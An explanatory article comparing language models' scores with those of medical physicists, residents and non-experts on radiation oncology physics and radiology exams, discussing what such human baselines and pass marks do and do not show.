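# Comparing language models with medical physicists and non-experts on radiation oncology physics questions

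## What does a medical physicist do, and what is a human baseline?

Medical physicists are responsible for the physics of radiation treatment, which includes calibrating the beams, ensuring the dose calculations are correct, checking treatment plans and overseeing radiation safety. Language models are programs, such as ChatGPT, that learn from very large amounts of text to write text of their own. Since 2023, researchers have given medical physicists and language models the same exam questions and compared their scores. A human baseline is people's score on a test, used as the reference for a model's score.

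*Evaluating Large Language Models on a Highly-specialized Topic, Radiation Oncology Physics* (Holmes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to compare language models with medical physicists and non-experts on radiation oncology physics. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher than the average medical physicist on its 100-question exam. The significance of that result depends on what medical physicists do and what an exam score measures.

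### From prescription to treatment

Most cancer patients treated with radiation receive it from a linear accelerator, a machine that aims a beam of high-energy X-rays or electrons at the tumor from outside the body. Others have brachytherapy, in which a doctor places a small radioactive source inside or next to the tumor. Both treatments must give the tumor a high dose while keeping the dose to surrounding organs low, and patients usually can't feel during treatment whether the dose is right.

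The radiation oncologist, a physician, decides whether to treat and writes the prescription: a total dose, in gray (one gray is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue), and the number of sessions to spread it over. The patient then has a CT scan in the position they will hold during treatment. On that scan, the oncologist outlines the region to treat. A dosimetrist uses planning software to choose the directions, shapes and strengths of the beams, and adjusts them until the calculated dose fits the prescription and spares the nearby organs. The dosimetrist may change the number of beams but not the prescribed total dose or number of sessions. Dosimetrists work closely with the oncologist and the physicist, according to the patient information source RTAnswers. Many started out as radiation therapists, the staff who position patients and run the machine.

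After the oncologist approves the plan, the physicist checks it and the patient's chart before the first treatment, a step called plan review. The physicist checks that the plan matches the prescription, that the calculated dose is believable and that the data reached the treatment machine intact. For complicated plans, the physicist often also runs the treatment with a detector on the table in place of the patient and compares the measured dose with the calculated one. Reviewers miss some errors. The therapists then deliver the treatment, session by session.

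A good deal of the physicist's work concerns no particular patient. An accelerator measures out radiation in monitor units (MU), and that number means nothing until a physicist has measured how much dose one MU delivers under standard conditions. Suppose the machine gives 1.02 centigray (hundredths of a gray) per MU at the depth where the dose peaks, and that 10 cm deep in the body the dose is 0.70 of the peak. To deliver 100 centigray at 10 cm, the machine needs

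100 / (1.02 × 0.70) ≈ 140 MU.

Holmes and colleagues included this calculation in their exam, and the arithmetic is easy once the 1.02 and the 0.70 are given. In a hospital, somebody has to measure those two numbers, and the physicist is responsible for them as well as for the arithmetic. If the 1.02 is wrong by 5%, every patient whose treatment depends on it gets a dose that is wrong by about 5% until someone notices.

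The five headings of the American Board of Radiology's *Therapeutic Medical Physics (TMP) Oral Exam Content* (2025) give a fair idea of the range of a medical physicist's work. The first four cover dosimetry (the measurement of dose), treatment machines, treatment planning, and brachytherapy, which is grouped with radiation protection and radiation biology. The fifth covers patient safety, data transfer, professionalism and ethics, including pre-treatment checks for individual patients and incident reporting.

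Physicists follow published protocols for much of this work. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) sets up task groups of specialists to write guidance on specific problems, and physicists refer to the resulting reports by number. TG-51 is the protocol for calibrating high-energy beams, TG-43 deals with dose in brachytherapy, TG-263 standardizes names and TG-275 covers plan and chart review. The *Task Group 142 report*, on quality assurance of accelerators, updates the tests and tolerances (how far a machine may drift before someone has to act) in an older report and adds recommendations for newer parts of the machine. Physicists sometimes adopt a method before there is guidance on it. The AAPM formed the group behind *AAPM TG report 330*, for example, because physicists were already using accelerators' built-in imaging panels for routine machine checks without formal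 AAPM recommendations.

Task group reports are authoritative because the AAPM's parent committees review and approve them. *Findings of the AAPM Ad Hoc Committee on Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2021) notes that it had not been through this approval and that readers should not take its recommendations as official. Task group reports are also convenient sources for exam questions because they settle points that would otherwise be open to argument. One question in the 100-question exam is about how often a hospital should calibrate an accelerator in a water tank under TG-51. The answer is every year, and a person or model that remembers the protocol can answer correctly without ever having done the calibration.

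### How a physicist becomes certified

In the United States, the American Board of Radiology certifies medical physicists as well as physicians who work with radiation. Its *Get Certified in Medical Physics (MP)* describes three parts, which candidates must pass in order.

Part 1 is a computer-based exam at the level of a second-year graduate student. Its General section takes about five hours and covers the core concepts of medical physics. Its Clinical section takes about three hours and covers anatomy, physiology, medical terminology and radiobiology, the study of the effects of radiation on living tissue. Candidates take Part 2 when they have finished, or are about to finish, their residency, a period of supervised clinical training. Part 2 is also computer-based, takes five hours and covers the candidate's specialty, which is therapeutic medical physics for those who work in radiation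 treatment. Most questions in both parts are multiple-choice.

Part 3 is an oral exam of about four hours with five examiners, each of whom asks questions from all five categories described above. The board uses it to judge whether candidates can apply what they know in a clinic, with an emphasis on clinical judgment, communication and decisions that come up in practice. According to Wagner, Newell and colleagues (2026) in *From the Executive Director*, an examiner scores each case from 68 to 72, and a candidate needs an average of 70 in a category to pass it. A 70 means that the examiner is confident the candidate can practice independently, safely and effectively. A 68 means a poor and potentially unsafe performance. Very rarely, a candidate fails a whole category for insisting on a dangerous course of action in a single case, however well the other cases went. In ordinary multiple-choice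 scoring, a wrong answer that would have doubled a patient's dose loses one mark, the same as a wrong answer about the resolution of a scanner.

The pass rates suggest that the oral exam tests something the written parts miss. In 2026, 76% of the 214 first-time candidates from accredited programs passed Part 2. That year, 192 people took the oral exam for the first time, all of whom had already passed both written parts. Of these, 58% passed outright, 26% failed and 16% got a conditional pass, which means they must retake one category. Pass rates depend on where examiners set the passing standard, so these figures can't show that one exam is harder than another.

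Radiation oncologists also have to pass a physics exam. The American Board of Radiology's *Study Guide for Medical Physics for Radiation Oncology*, which is for physicians, divides that exam into seven domains and gives each a range of weights, such as 19% to 21% for treatment planning and 12% to 14% for brachytherapy. The exam by Holmes and colleagues has the same seven domains, and the number of questions in each is the midpoint of the board's range (20 on treatment planning, 13 on brachytherapy). They designed it around the recommended physics curriculum for radiation oncology residents, who are doctors in training. So the physicists in that study took an exam modeled on what doctors need to know about physics. Physicists ought to know this material, and many teach it, but the exam is further from their own certification than the phrase "medical physics exam" suggests.

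### The vocabulary of testing

An item is a test question and its answer options. The answer key lists the answers that count as correct, and accuracy is the share of items answered in agreement with the key. In the first item of the 100-question exam, the test-taker has to choose which particle an electric field cannot accelerate: a proton, an electron, a neutron or a positron. The key gives the neutron, because an electric field pushes only on charged particles. Many people who have never seen an accelerator could get this right from school physics.

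In its *Item Writers' Guide* (2018), the American Board of Radiology separates items that test recall, like this one, from items in which candidates must apply knowledge to a situation or solve a problem. The guide also shows how the wrong options, or distractors, affect an item's difficulty, using a question about the capital of Arizona. A candidate with a vague sense of American geography can pick Phoenix over Albuquerque, Dallas and Sacramento, but has to know something about Arizona to pick it over Tucson, Flagstaff and Yuma. Scores would differ between the two versions even though both test the same fact, so accuracy depends on the item writer as well as on the person or model answering.

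The chance level is the score to expect from random guessing. In the exam by Holmes and colleagues, 98 items have four options and two have five, so a guesser can expect 98 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/5 = 24.9 correct answers out of 100. Most guessers will score within about nine marks of that figure, so a score of 30 is weak evidence that someone knows anything about the subject.

Holmes and colleagues gave their human test-takers three hours and a basic calculator for a closed-book exam, which is one taken without notes or reference works. The American Board of Radiology similarly limits candidates in the written parts of its exam to a calculator built into the exam software or one of a few approved models. Hospital work is open-book, so a physicist who has forgotten a correction factor can and should look it up.

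In these studies, an expert is a person trained in the subject of the test, and a non-expert is a person without that training. Their scores are the expert and non-expert baselines. Both labels are used loosely. The nine medical physicists in the 2023 study were four experienced board-certified physicists, three residents and two research fellows, so not all of the experts had finished qualifying. The six non-experts had advanced degrees in electrical engineering, computer engineering or computer science, so they were rather unlike the general public.

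A pass mark is the score an examining body requires for a pass. The body sets it by rule, and nobody has to have scored it, so it is not a human baseline, though people often mistake it for one. In an example from the American Board of Radiology's *Exam Scoring and Results*, two candidates score 375 and 360 against a passing standard of 350, and both pass regardless of the difference between them. Babcock's *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams* explains that panels of certified practitioners set the board's standard by imagining a candidate who would only just deserve to pass. A model that reaches the pass mark has matched that imagined candidate, and most real candidates are better.

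### Three claims that rest on a human baseline

Researchers use human baselines to argue that a test is hard, that a model knows as much as an expert, or that a model could do an expert's work. Each claim needs its own evidence, though writers easily confuse them.

To show that a test is hard because it requires special knowledge, researchers need non-experts to score near chance and experts to score well above it. The gap shows that training helps, but not what kind of thinking the questions require, since a test of obscure abbreviations would produce the same gap.

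To claim that a model knows as much as an expert, researchers need experts who are reasonably typical of their profession and numerous enough to give a meaningful average. The experts and the model should answer the same questions under comparable conditions, and the answer key has to be right. There should also be no contamination, meaning that neither the questions nor their answers were in the model's training data. Ding, Holmes and colleagues (2026) make such a claim in *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology*, where they write that five models from 2024 "achieved expert-level performance". Their evidence is a later study that reused the original study's 100 questions with the answer options shuffled. In discussing the original study, they recommend such models for recalling facts, teaching and preliminary reasoning, provided that experts check the output.

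Evidence that a model could do an expert's work has to come from that work, which includes plans with real errors in them, machines that have drifted, and prescriptions that look odd for a particular patient. Written exams help certify physicists, but the board does not certify anyone on them alone. A physicist with a high written score has also been through a residency or is partway through one. The score is informative about their practice partly because high scores and residency training usually come together, whereas a model can have the score without the training.

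Holmes and colleagues did not make this third claim. They warned that their exam does not represent the detailed daily work of medical physicists, and they thought it "highly improbable" that GPT-4 could fill the role. From this they inferred that the exam tests somewhat superficial knowledge, since otherwise GPT-4's score would imply that it could do the job. The warning is sound, but the inference is weaker because it assumes GPT-4 could not do the job, which nobody in the study had tested. They may well have been right about GPT-4, but finding out whether a model can do a physicist's work requires testing it on some of that work.

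## What happened when models and physicists answered the same 100 questions?

By early 2023, GPT-4 had scored above the 90th percentile on the SAT and the American bar exam. Holmes and colleagues, most of whom worked in radiation oncology at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, doubted that such popular exams were a good test of a model, because the internet is full of preparation material for them. In 2022, about 342,000 people took the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, while only 162 medical school graduates applied for residencies in radiation oncology. Models presumably have much less text about radiation oncology physics to learn from, so a high score should be harder to reach from memory. The researchers also worried that people may rely more on a model's answers about an obscure subject and be less likely to notice its mistakes.

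### The exam and the people who took it

Jiajian Shen, an experienced medical physicist, wrote the 100 questions, and Holmes and Wei Liu edited them. The exam has seven topics.

| Topic | Items | What one of the items asks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic physics | 12 | Which of four processes is not an interaction between photons and matter |
| Radiation measurements | 10 | How to correct a detector reading for air temperature and pressure |
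| Treatment planning | 20 | How wide a gap to leave on the skin between two neighboring spine fields |
| Imaging | 17 | Why MRI can't replace CT for accurate dose calculation |
| Brachytherapy | 13 | Which instrument to use to find a radioactive seed lost in the operating room |
| Advanced planning and special procedures | 16 | How far from the machine a patient 180 cm tall must be for the beam to cover the whole body |
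| Safety, quality assurance and radiation protection | 12 | How far a machine's output may drift from month to month under TG-142 |

Seventeen of the 100 items require a calculation, and some of these require much more knowledge of physics than others. One asks how long it takes to send a CT scan of 2,000 slices, each with 512 × 512 pixels of two bytes, at 2 gigabytes per second. This needs only arithmetic, since the scan is about 1 gigabyte and so takes half a second. Another asks which wedge (a filter that tilts the dose across a beam) gives the most uniform dose for two beams 100° apart. The arithmetic is just as easy, but the test-taker has to know that the wedge angle should be 90° minus half the angle between the beams, which gives a 40° wedge.

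The authors wrote their own questions to avoid contamination. But Grandinetti and McBeth (2024), in *From Generalist to Specialist*, describe the questions as similar to those from RAPHEX, an annual practice exam in medical physics, and say many were identical to items they themselves used from the 2023 RAPHEX therapy exam. They don't list the matching items, so it is hard to tell how much the overlap matters.

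Fifteen volunteers took the exam: nine medical physicists, only four of whom were board-certified, and six non-experts. The paper's acknowledgments, although, list 16 people by name as having taken it, including two of the paper's authors. In their 2026 review, Ding and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the original study, call the nine physicists "a cohort of practicing medical physicists". That description fits the four certified physicists better than the two research fellows in the group.

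Holmes and colleagues tested four models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (both through ChatGPT), Google's Bard, and the open model BLOOMZ. They ran the exam once on BLOOMZ and five times on each of the others, usually in batches of 20 questions. They reworded the instructions for each attempt but always asked for only the answer. A model's score is the average over its attempts, and a human group's score is the average over its members.

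### The scores in 2023

GPT-4 averaged about 76% and the medical physicists about 68%. Holmes and colleagues show the physicists' average only in a chart; the 68% figure comes from Grandinetti and McBeth.

Other published results give a rough check on the physicists' average score. Holmes and colleagues also took a group vote, using the physicists' most common answer to each question, and it scored 23 points above that average. In a later study by some of the same authors, a model that scored 94% beat the group vote, while a model that scored 90% apparently did not. The vote would then have scored between 90% and 94%, which puts the physicists' average between about 67% and 71%.

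GPT-4 answered about eight more of the 100 questions correctly than the average physicist. It was ahead in nearly all topics, but the physicists did better on the 17 calculation questions. The non-experts scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and Bard did only slightly better. GPT-3.5 and BLOOMZ scored well above the non-experts but below the physicists.

A lead of eight questions is small enough for the scoring rule to matter. Grandinetti and McBeth gave several models 128 questions from the 2023 RAPHEX exam, five times each, and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right all five times. GPT-4 scored 66%. They compared this with the 68% scored by the physicists in the 2023 study, who had answered different questions, and concluded that GPT-4 was just below human performance.

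On the original exam, GPT-4 answered 67% of the questions correctly in all five attempts. The stricter rule would therefore have put it slightly behind the physicists there too, even though its average score gave it an eight-point lead on the same answers. The average is the fairer measure here because each physicist took the exam only once and kept the marks for lucky guesses, while a model that has to be right all five times loses most of them.

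### What GPT-4 wrote when it explained its answers

Holmes and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the exam again and asked it to explain each answer before choosing a letter. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the model writes out a formula and an intermediate result first, both can influence the letter it chooses, which isn't possible when it has to give the letter immediately.

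GPT-4's score rose by 5 points to roughly 80%, higher than in any of its earlier attempts. It improved most on the brachytherapy and calculation questions. The paper's percentages imply that it now got 12 of the 17 calculations right. Each calculation is worth almost 6 percentage points of the calculation score, so one or two answers can change that score considerably.

The paper includes GPT-4's explanations for questions 61 to 70, most of which are about brachytherapy. Eight of GPT-4's ten answers match the answer key.

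Question 61 is about a radioactive source with an activity of 10 curies. GPT-4 correctly converted this to 370 gigabecquerels but then chose the option that gave 37 gigabecquerels, so it lost the mark.

In question 63, the opposite happened. The question asks for the initial dose rate of a prostate implant of iodine-125 seeds that will deliver 120 gray in total. Iodine-125 has a half-life of about 60 days. The total dose from a decaying source is the initial dose rate times the half-life, divided by ln 2 (about 0.693), so the initial rate is

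120 × 0.693 / 60 ≈ 1.39 gray per day, or about 5.8 centigray per hour.

The closest option is 5.9. GPT-4's formula divides by ln 2 where it should multiply. Evaluated correctly, that formula gives about 12 centigray per hour, which is not among the options. GPT-4 still wrote 5.9 as the result and was marked correct.

Question 67 is about the dose at the surface of a cylindrical applicator, 3 cm in diameter, with a source that stops at a series of points along its axis. The plan delivers 700 centigray to tissue 5 mm outside the surface, which is 2 cm from the axis. The surface is 1.5 cm from the axis. Close to a line of source positions, dose is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so the surface gets about 700 × 2 / 1.5 = 933 centigray, which is the answer in the key. Someone who treats the source as a single point will square the ratio and get 1,244, which is one of the wrong options.

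GPT-4 made a different mistake. It used 5 mm and 15 mm as the two distances, calculated a surface dose of 77.8 centigray, and picked 500 as the closest option. The surface is nearer to the source than the prescription point, so its dose has to be higher than 700, and a physicist could have ruled out 500 even after forgetting the formula.

The ten explanations show that GPT-4 was right for the wrong reasons at least once, which a score based only on answer letters would not reveal. Ten are too few to estimate how often this happened.

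### Newer models on the same exam

Wang, Holmes and colleagues (2025) gave the same 100 questions to five newer models in *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, first posted in December 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 90% and its o1-preview 94%. Meta's LLaMA 3.1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet all averaged above 80%.

| Test-taker | Average score | How they answered |
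|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | |
| Six non-experts | close to 25% | once each, closed book |
| GPT-3.5 | about 54% | letters only |
| Nine medical physicists | about 68% | once each, closed book |
| GPT-4 | about 76% | letters only |
| GPT-4o | about 90% | free to reason first |
| o1-preview | about 94% | free to reason first |

Wang and colleagues reused the nine physicists' answers from 2023 and did not test any new people, so every comparison between a model and experts on these 100 questions relies on the same nine physicists. Testing more models therefore adds no information about how well physicists do on the exam.

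The models in the table also answered under different conditions. Wang and colleagues asked each model to solve the problem, so it could reason before answering, whereas GPT-4 scored 76% in attempts where it could give only letters. GPT-4 gained 5 points when it explained its answers, so perhaps a third of the 14-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o comes from the instructions. The rest is still a large improvement for about a year and a half.

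Holmes and colleagues had also published the questions and answer key in April 2023, before these newer models came out. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the models might have been trained on them, so they shuffled the answer options. They attributed the rising scores to more training text from the field, larger models and better training methods, but they did no experiment that could separate these causes from one another or from any effect of training on the published questions.

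Wang and colleagues call all five models "expert-level" because their averages were above 80%. A score of 80% is at least 12 points above the average physicist's in the 2023 study but about 11 points below the physicists' group vote. Only o1-preview beat the group vote on the whole exam, but both o1-preview and GPT-4o beat it on the calculation items, where GPT-4 had scored below the average physicist.

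On seven questions, all five models gave a wrong answer at least once. These included the cylinder question and questions about the order of materials in a treatment room door, the settings a dosimetrist typically chooses, and how often to assume a nurse station beside the treatment room is occupied. Wang and colleagues conclude that models may still struggle with questions that depend on clinical experience. This is plausible, although a question that every model gets wrong may also have a mistake in its answer key.

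Later work has moved to other exams. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for Zero-Shot Multimodal Medical Reasoning in Radiology and Radiation Oncology* (2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 136 of 150 different physics questions correctly (90.7%). It compares this score with a pass mark of about 70% to 75% for Part 1 of the American Board of Radiology's physics exam. The board did not set that mark for these 150 questions, and it doesn't show how people would score on them. The result shows that GPT-5 knows a lot of medical physics, but it can't be added to the table above.

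### Does GPT-4's score show that the exam is superficial?

Holmes and colleagues thought GPT-4's performance was extraordinary and recommended it as a knowledgeable assistant to experts. But since they did not believe it could do a physicist's job, they took its high score as a sign that the exam tests somewhat superficial knowledge.

On this basis, they suggested that radiation oncology may need to reconsider how it certifies people, since there will be less need to work hard at learning superficial knowledge. They also suggested that language models could be used to test for superficiality, with more emphasis in future on knowledge the models lack.

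Someone who trusts the exam more as a measure of competence could argue from the same scores that GPT-4 is closer to being competent than people assume. The scores can't settle whether this or the less trusting view of the exam is right, because the study did not test whether GPT-4 could do the job.

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 newer models on calculations that physicists do by hand, and four got at least 99.3% right. Yet when one of these four, Claude Opus 5.5, had to check a colleague's answer, it accepted 6 of 20 wrong results, all caused by leaving out a correction that it applied every time in its own calculations. It was reasonable in 2023 to doubt that GPT-4 could do a physicist's job, but whether the newest models can may depend on the task.

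Even if GPT-4 could not have done a medical physicist's job, the exam could still test deep knowledge, because that knowledge is only part of the job. GPT-4 could not lower a detector into a water tank, look at a treatment machine or notice that a therapist seemed unsure about a patient's setup. A retired professor of medical physics with no access to a hospital couldn't do these things either, but that wouldn't make the professor's knowledge superficial.

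Holmes and colleagues warn that the exam does not represent daily work. This is enough to explain how GPT-4 could do well on it and still be unfit for the job, without also assuming that the questions are shallow. Wang and colleagues give only this simpler explanation. They write that clinical work involves ambiguity, data from several sources, teamwork and patient safety, while exam questions are clearly defined and have objective answers.

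The questions and GPT-4's answers provide better evidence of superficiality. Many of the items ask for a single fact, such as the tolerance in a published protocol. GPT-4 got the iodine question right using an incorrect formula. When the researchers replaced every correct option with "none of the above", GPT-4 scored only 55% even with explanations, which suggests that it often relied on recognizing the right option. These findings support the narrower claim that a test-taker can answer some of the items correctly without understanding the physics, and that claim doesn't depend on whether GPT-4 could work in a hospital.

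If language models were used to test whether questions are superficial, the results would also change with every new model. GPT-3.5 missed about 46 of the 100 questions, GPT-4 about 24 and o1-preview about 6. By this test, many of the same questions went from deep to superficial in two years. The questions that the newer models kept missing do not look especially deep either. For example, it is useful when designing a treatment room to know how much of the time to assume that a nurse station is occupied, but this is a convention that people can look up. Models miss some questions because the answer rarely appears in their training text or because practice differs between hospitals, and neither reason makes a question deep.

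This exam also supports only limited conclusions about the certification of physicists. If the 100 questions are superficial, similar questions in the board's written exams are worth examining, but that would be weak evidence about the oral exam that follows them.

Even knowledge that a model can supply may be worth learning. Ding and colleagues recommend that experts check a model's output, and to do that they need to know something about the subject. GPT-4's answer to the cylinder question looked reasonable because it named a physical law, showed a calculation and chose the closest option. A reader had to know that the dose rises toward the source to see that 500 centigray was impossible, and that fact is about as basic as anything on the exam.

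## How are human scores collected for medical question sets?

Holmes and colleagues got their human scores from 15 volunteers who sat the whole exam. Experts' time is expensive, and researchers who test models on medical questions often use cheaper comparisons. They test trainees, take the average score from a commercial practice site, ask a single doctor or compare the model with a pass mark. Some report no human score at all. The resulting numbers look alike in a table, but the people tested differ widely, and a pass mark doesn't measure any particular group's performance.

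### Trainees

In *Large language models in radiology exams*, Atlanoğlu and Gedik (2026) compared four models with 18 radiology residents (doctors training to interpret medical images). The 100 multiple-choice questions covered five branches of radiology and included no pictures. The figure of 18 comes from the number of answers they report for each year of training.

| Year of training | Residents | Average score |
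|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 58.7% |
| Second | 3 | 66.0% |
| Third | 8 | 75.8% |

The models scored between 84% and 90%. The 18 residents averaged 67.5%, so the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was about 22 points ahead of the average resident, but only about 14 points ahead of the average third-year resident. If more beginners had taken part, the human average would have been lower and Gemini's lead on the same questions would have been larger.

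Separating the residents by year avoids this problem. It also helps in judging the questions, since a rise in scores with training is some evidence that they test something residents learn. Scores rose unevenly, though. In interventional radiology, where doctors use imaging to guide procedures, the second-years scored 55% and the first-years 59%. Three second-years answered 20 questions each, so the gap is about two answers.

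The residents answered in Turkish and the models in English. This probably made little difference, because ChatGPT-5 and Gemini also took the test in Turkish and their scores changed by only one point. Atlanoğlu and Gedik don't state how long the residents had or whether they could consult books. No qualified radiologist took the test, so we can't use the results to compare the models with people who have finished training.

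### Users of a question bank

Doctors preparing for exams often practice on commercial question banks, which record everyone's answers. A researcher with access to such a bank gets a human score for thousands of questions without recruiting participants.

*Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination* (Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani, 2023) used 1,956 questions from such a bank. For each question, the site showed the percentage of users who had answered correctly. The human score, 73.8%, is the average of those percentages. GPT-4 scored 85.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 66.8%.

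It is therefore possible that nobody scored 73.8%, or even answered all 1,956 questions. The published standard deviation of 17.9 points measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. Without a similar figure for how much the users differ in ability, there is no way to work out what share of them GPT-4 beat.

Schubert and colleagues also did not know exactly how well trained the users were. The bank is for exam practice, but neurologists can also use it to earn continuing education credits. Some users may have answered the same questions more than once, which would raise the human score.

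The question bank gives more detailed results for individual questions. The physics exam had only nine test-takers, so the share who got a question right could only vary in steps of 11 percentage points. Schubert and colleagues could sort their questions by difficulty much more finely, and they found that the models mostly struggled with the same questions as people.

They also separated questions that test memory and basic understanding from questions that require applying or analyzing something. Users scored about 74% on both kinds. GPT-4 scored 88.5% on the first kind and 82.0% on the second, so its lead over users fell from about 15 points to about 8.

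### One doctor

In China, doctors must pass a national exam to be promoted from resident to attending physician. In a 2026 comparison, one board-certified radiation oncologist and four models answered 562 mock questions for the radiation oncology version. The oncologist worked without books, as in the real exam.

| Test-taker | Correct answers out of 562 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Max | 485 | 86.3% |
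| DeepSeek V3.2 | 479 | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 464 | 82.6% |
| The radiation oncologist | 457 | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 | 422 | 75.1% |

Qwen's five-point lead over the doctor on 562 questions is statistically significant (p = 0.02), so it is unlikely to be due to luck in which questions were on the exam. The significance test does not account for luck in which doctor took the exam. The result is good evidence that Qwen would beat this doctor on similar questions, but another radiation oncologist might have scored 75% or 90%. The researchers acknowledge this and call the comparison an illustrative reference that does not show general superiority over radiation oncologists.

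The doctor also had the advantage over GPT-5 of being familiar with Chinese statistics and guidelines, which has little to do with skill. The researchers examined the 76 of GPT-5's 140 wrong answers in which its reasoning was clear enough to follow. In 49 of them, GPT-5 had relied on Western statistics or international guidelines that conflict with Chinese ones. For example, it put head and neck tumors at under 5% of all cancers, which is right for the United States. The answer key has 5% to 10%, because some of these tumors are more common in China. An American radiation oncologist might well have lost the same mark, so a human baseline from one country's doctors partly measures familiarity with that country's medicine.

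### A pass mark instead of people

Pass marks are attractive as human benchmarks because researchers don't have to test anyone and the marks seem to carry the authority of an examining body. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for Zero-Shot Multimodal Medical Reasoning in Radiology and Radiation Oncology*, from August 2025, uses a pass mark as its only human reference point. The researchers wrote or collected 150 questions in the style of certification exams in radiation oncology physics, and had the models answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5 scored 90.7%, and the smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% and 73.3%. The paper lists the older GPT-4o's score as 83.3% in the results but 78.0% in the abstract.

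The researchers say the pass mark for Part 1 of the American Board of Radiology's physics exam is 70% to 75%, but they cite no source. They use this range to conclude that GPT-5 can operate at or above the level expected of entry-level physicists who are eligible for certification.

The American Board of Radiology's explanation of its exam scoring doesn't give the percentage of correct answers needed to pass. Its panels review the questions before each exam, so that percentage can differ from one exam to the next. The passing standard of 350 in the board's example is a score on a converted scale, not a number of questions. After the exam, the board reviews the questions again and may drop any that performed badly. According to the board's *FAQs* on its radiation oncology exams, it never decides in advance what share of candidates will pass.

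Candidates need a grade of 70 on the examiners' scale to pass the board's oral exams, which is not the same as answering 70% of questions correctly. The American Board of Optometry rejects flat percentage pass marks in *CAP Assessments*, arguing that an arbitrarily chosen mark such as 70% is not legally defensible for this type of exam.

A passing score of 70% to 75% may still be about right for some past exams, but GPT-5-nano would pass at 70% and fail at 75%. Part 1 is also the wrong exam for the researchers' conclusion, since candidates still have two more exams to take. Many of the 150 questions cover subjects such as treatment planning systems and quality assurance, which seem closer to the specialty exam.

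### How examiners set a pass mark

The American Board of Radiology uses the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, who described it in 1971. The panel first agrees on what a barely passing candidate is like. Babcock describes this imagined candidate as someone who practices safely and does well with typical cases. The candidate can tell when something is wrong but may not know exactly why, and may struggle with rare cases or the latest equipment.

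Each panelist then takes the exam and decides for each question whether that candidate would answer correctly. The panelists discuss some of the questions and can change their decisions. The average of their judgments gives a provisional pass mark.

Cooke, who served on a panel for diagnostic radiology, recalls in *Volunteer Gets Hands-On Knowledge of Angoff Process* that the hard part was judging what a competent radiologist would know. Panelists easily slip into judging what one should know, which would give a higher pass mark. They also disagree with one another, which the board expects because it deliberately picks people from different regions and kinds of practice.

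Here are invented ratings from three judges for five questions on the 100-question physics exam. A 1 means that the barely passing candidate would answer correctly, and a 0 means that they would not.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which particle an electric field can't accelerate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| How often to calibrate an accelerator in water under TG-51 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
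| How many MU deliver 100 centigray at a depth of 10 cm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Which wedge to use for two beams 100° apart | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| The dose at the surface of a brachytherapy cylinder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |

The pass mark is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Judge A alone would have set it at 80% and Judge C at 40%, which is why boards use panels.

If the examiners replaced the cylinder question with one that all three judges expected the candidate to get right, the total would rise to 4 and the pass mark to 80%, even though the judges' idea of a competent physicist hadn't changed. A pass mark therefore applies only to the questions it was set for. A panel would have had to judge the 150 questions to determine what score on them should count as a pass.

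The pass mark also depends on how examiners phrase the task. In COKO's *how the exam is marked and receiving results*, an Ontario regulator's guide for applicants, panelists estimate the percentage of minimally competent applicants who will answer each question correctly. For the five questions above, a panel might estimate 95%, 90%, 70%, 40% and 25%, which adds up to 3.2 correct answers and a pass mark of 64%. This differs from the result of yes-or-no judgments partly because percentages can account for guessing. A candidate who has no idea about the cylinder still has a one-in-four chance of picking the right option.

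### "Near-expert" without an expert's score

In *Evaluating the capability of large language models in radiotherapy*, Kadoya, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) gave five models 1,178 multiple-choice questions from the 2020 to 2023 Japanese certification exams for medical physicists, radiologists and radiation oncologists. They left out 91 other questions because these relied on images, conflicted with newer guidelines or seemed inappropriate to the experts who wrote the answers.

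| Exam | Questions | ChatGPT-5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ChatGPT-5 | Grok 4 Heavy | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical physicist | 556 | 95.9% | 91.4% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 83.7% |
| Radiologist | 386 | 95.6% | 91.5% | 86.1% | 78.7% | 79.9% |
| Radiation oncologist | 236 | 90.3% | 79.0% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 63.9% |

Kadoya and colleagues describe ChatGPT-5 Pro's average of almost 95% as near-expert, but they don't report the exams' pass marks or any candidate's score. The only experts in the study are therefore the experienced medical physicists and radiation oncologists who worked out the answers, which the Japanese boards don't publish. A score of 95% means that the model agreed with these experts on 95% of the questions. The study can't show whether an individual Japanese physicist would agree with them more often than that or considerably less often.

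All five models did worst on the radiation oncologist exam. Without human scores, it is impossible to tell whether that exam is harder for everyone or whether models are weaker in that field.

The same problem affects individual questions. All five models accepted a statement that patients with left breast cancer should hold their breath after breathing out to reduce the dose to the heart. Patients should hold it after breathing in, because full lungs move the heart away from the breast. The Japanese words for breathing in and breathing out differ by one character, and Kadoya and colleagues suspect that the models mixed them up. A candidate reading quickly could make the same mistake, and records of candidates' answers would show how many did.

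### No human score at all

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared models only with one another in *Benchmarking large language models*. Their 1,053 questions come from an official practice book for the Chinese exam in radiation oncology technology. Physicists take this exam, and so do the people who position patients and run treatment machines. Each question has five options, so guessing would give about 20%.

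| Model | In Chinese | In English translation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, expert setting | 99.8% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek, fast setting | 98.4% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 62.6% |

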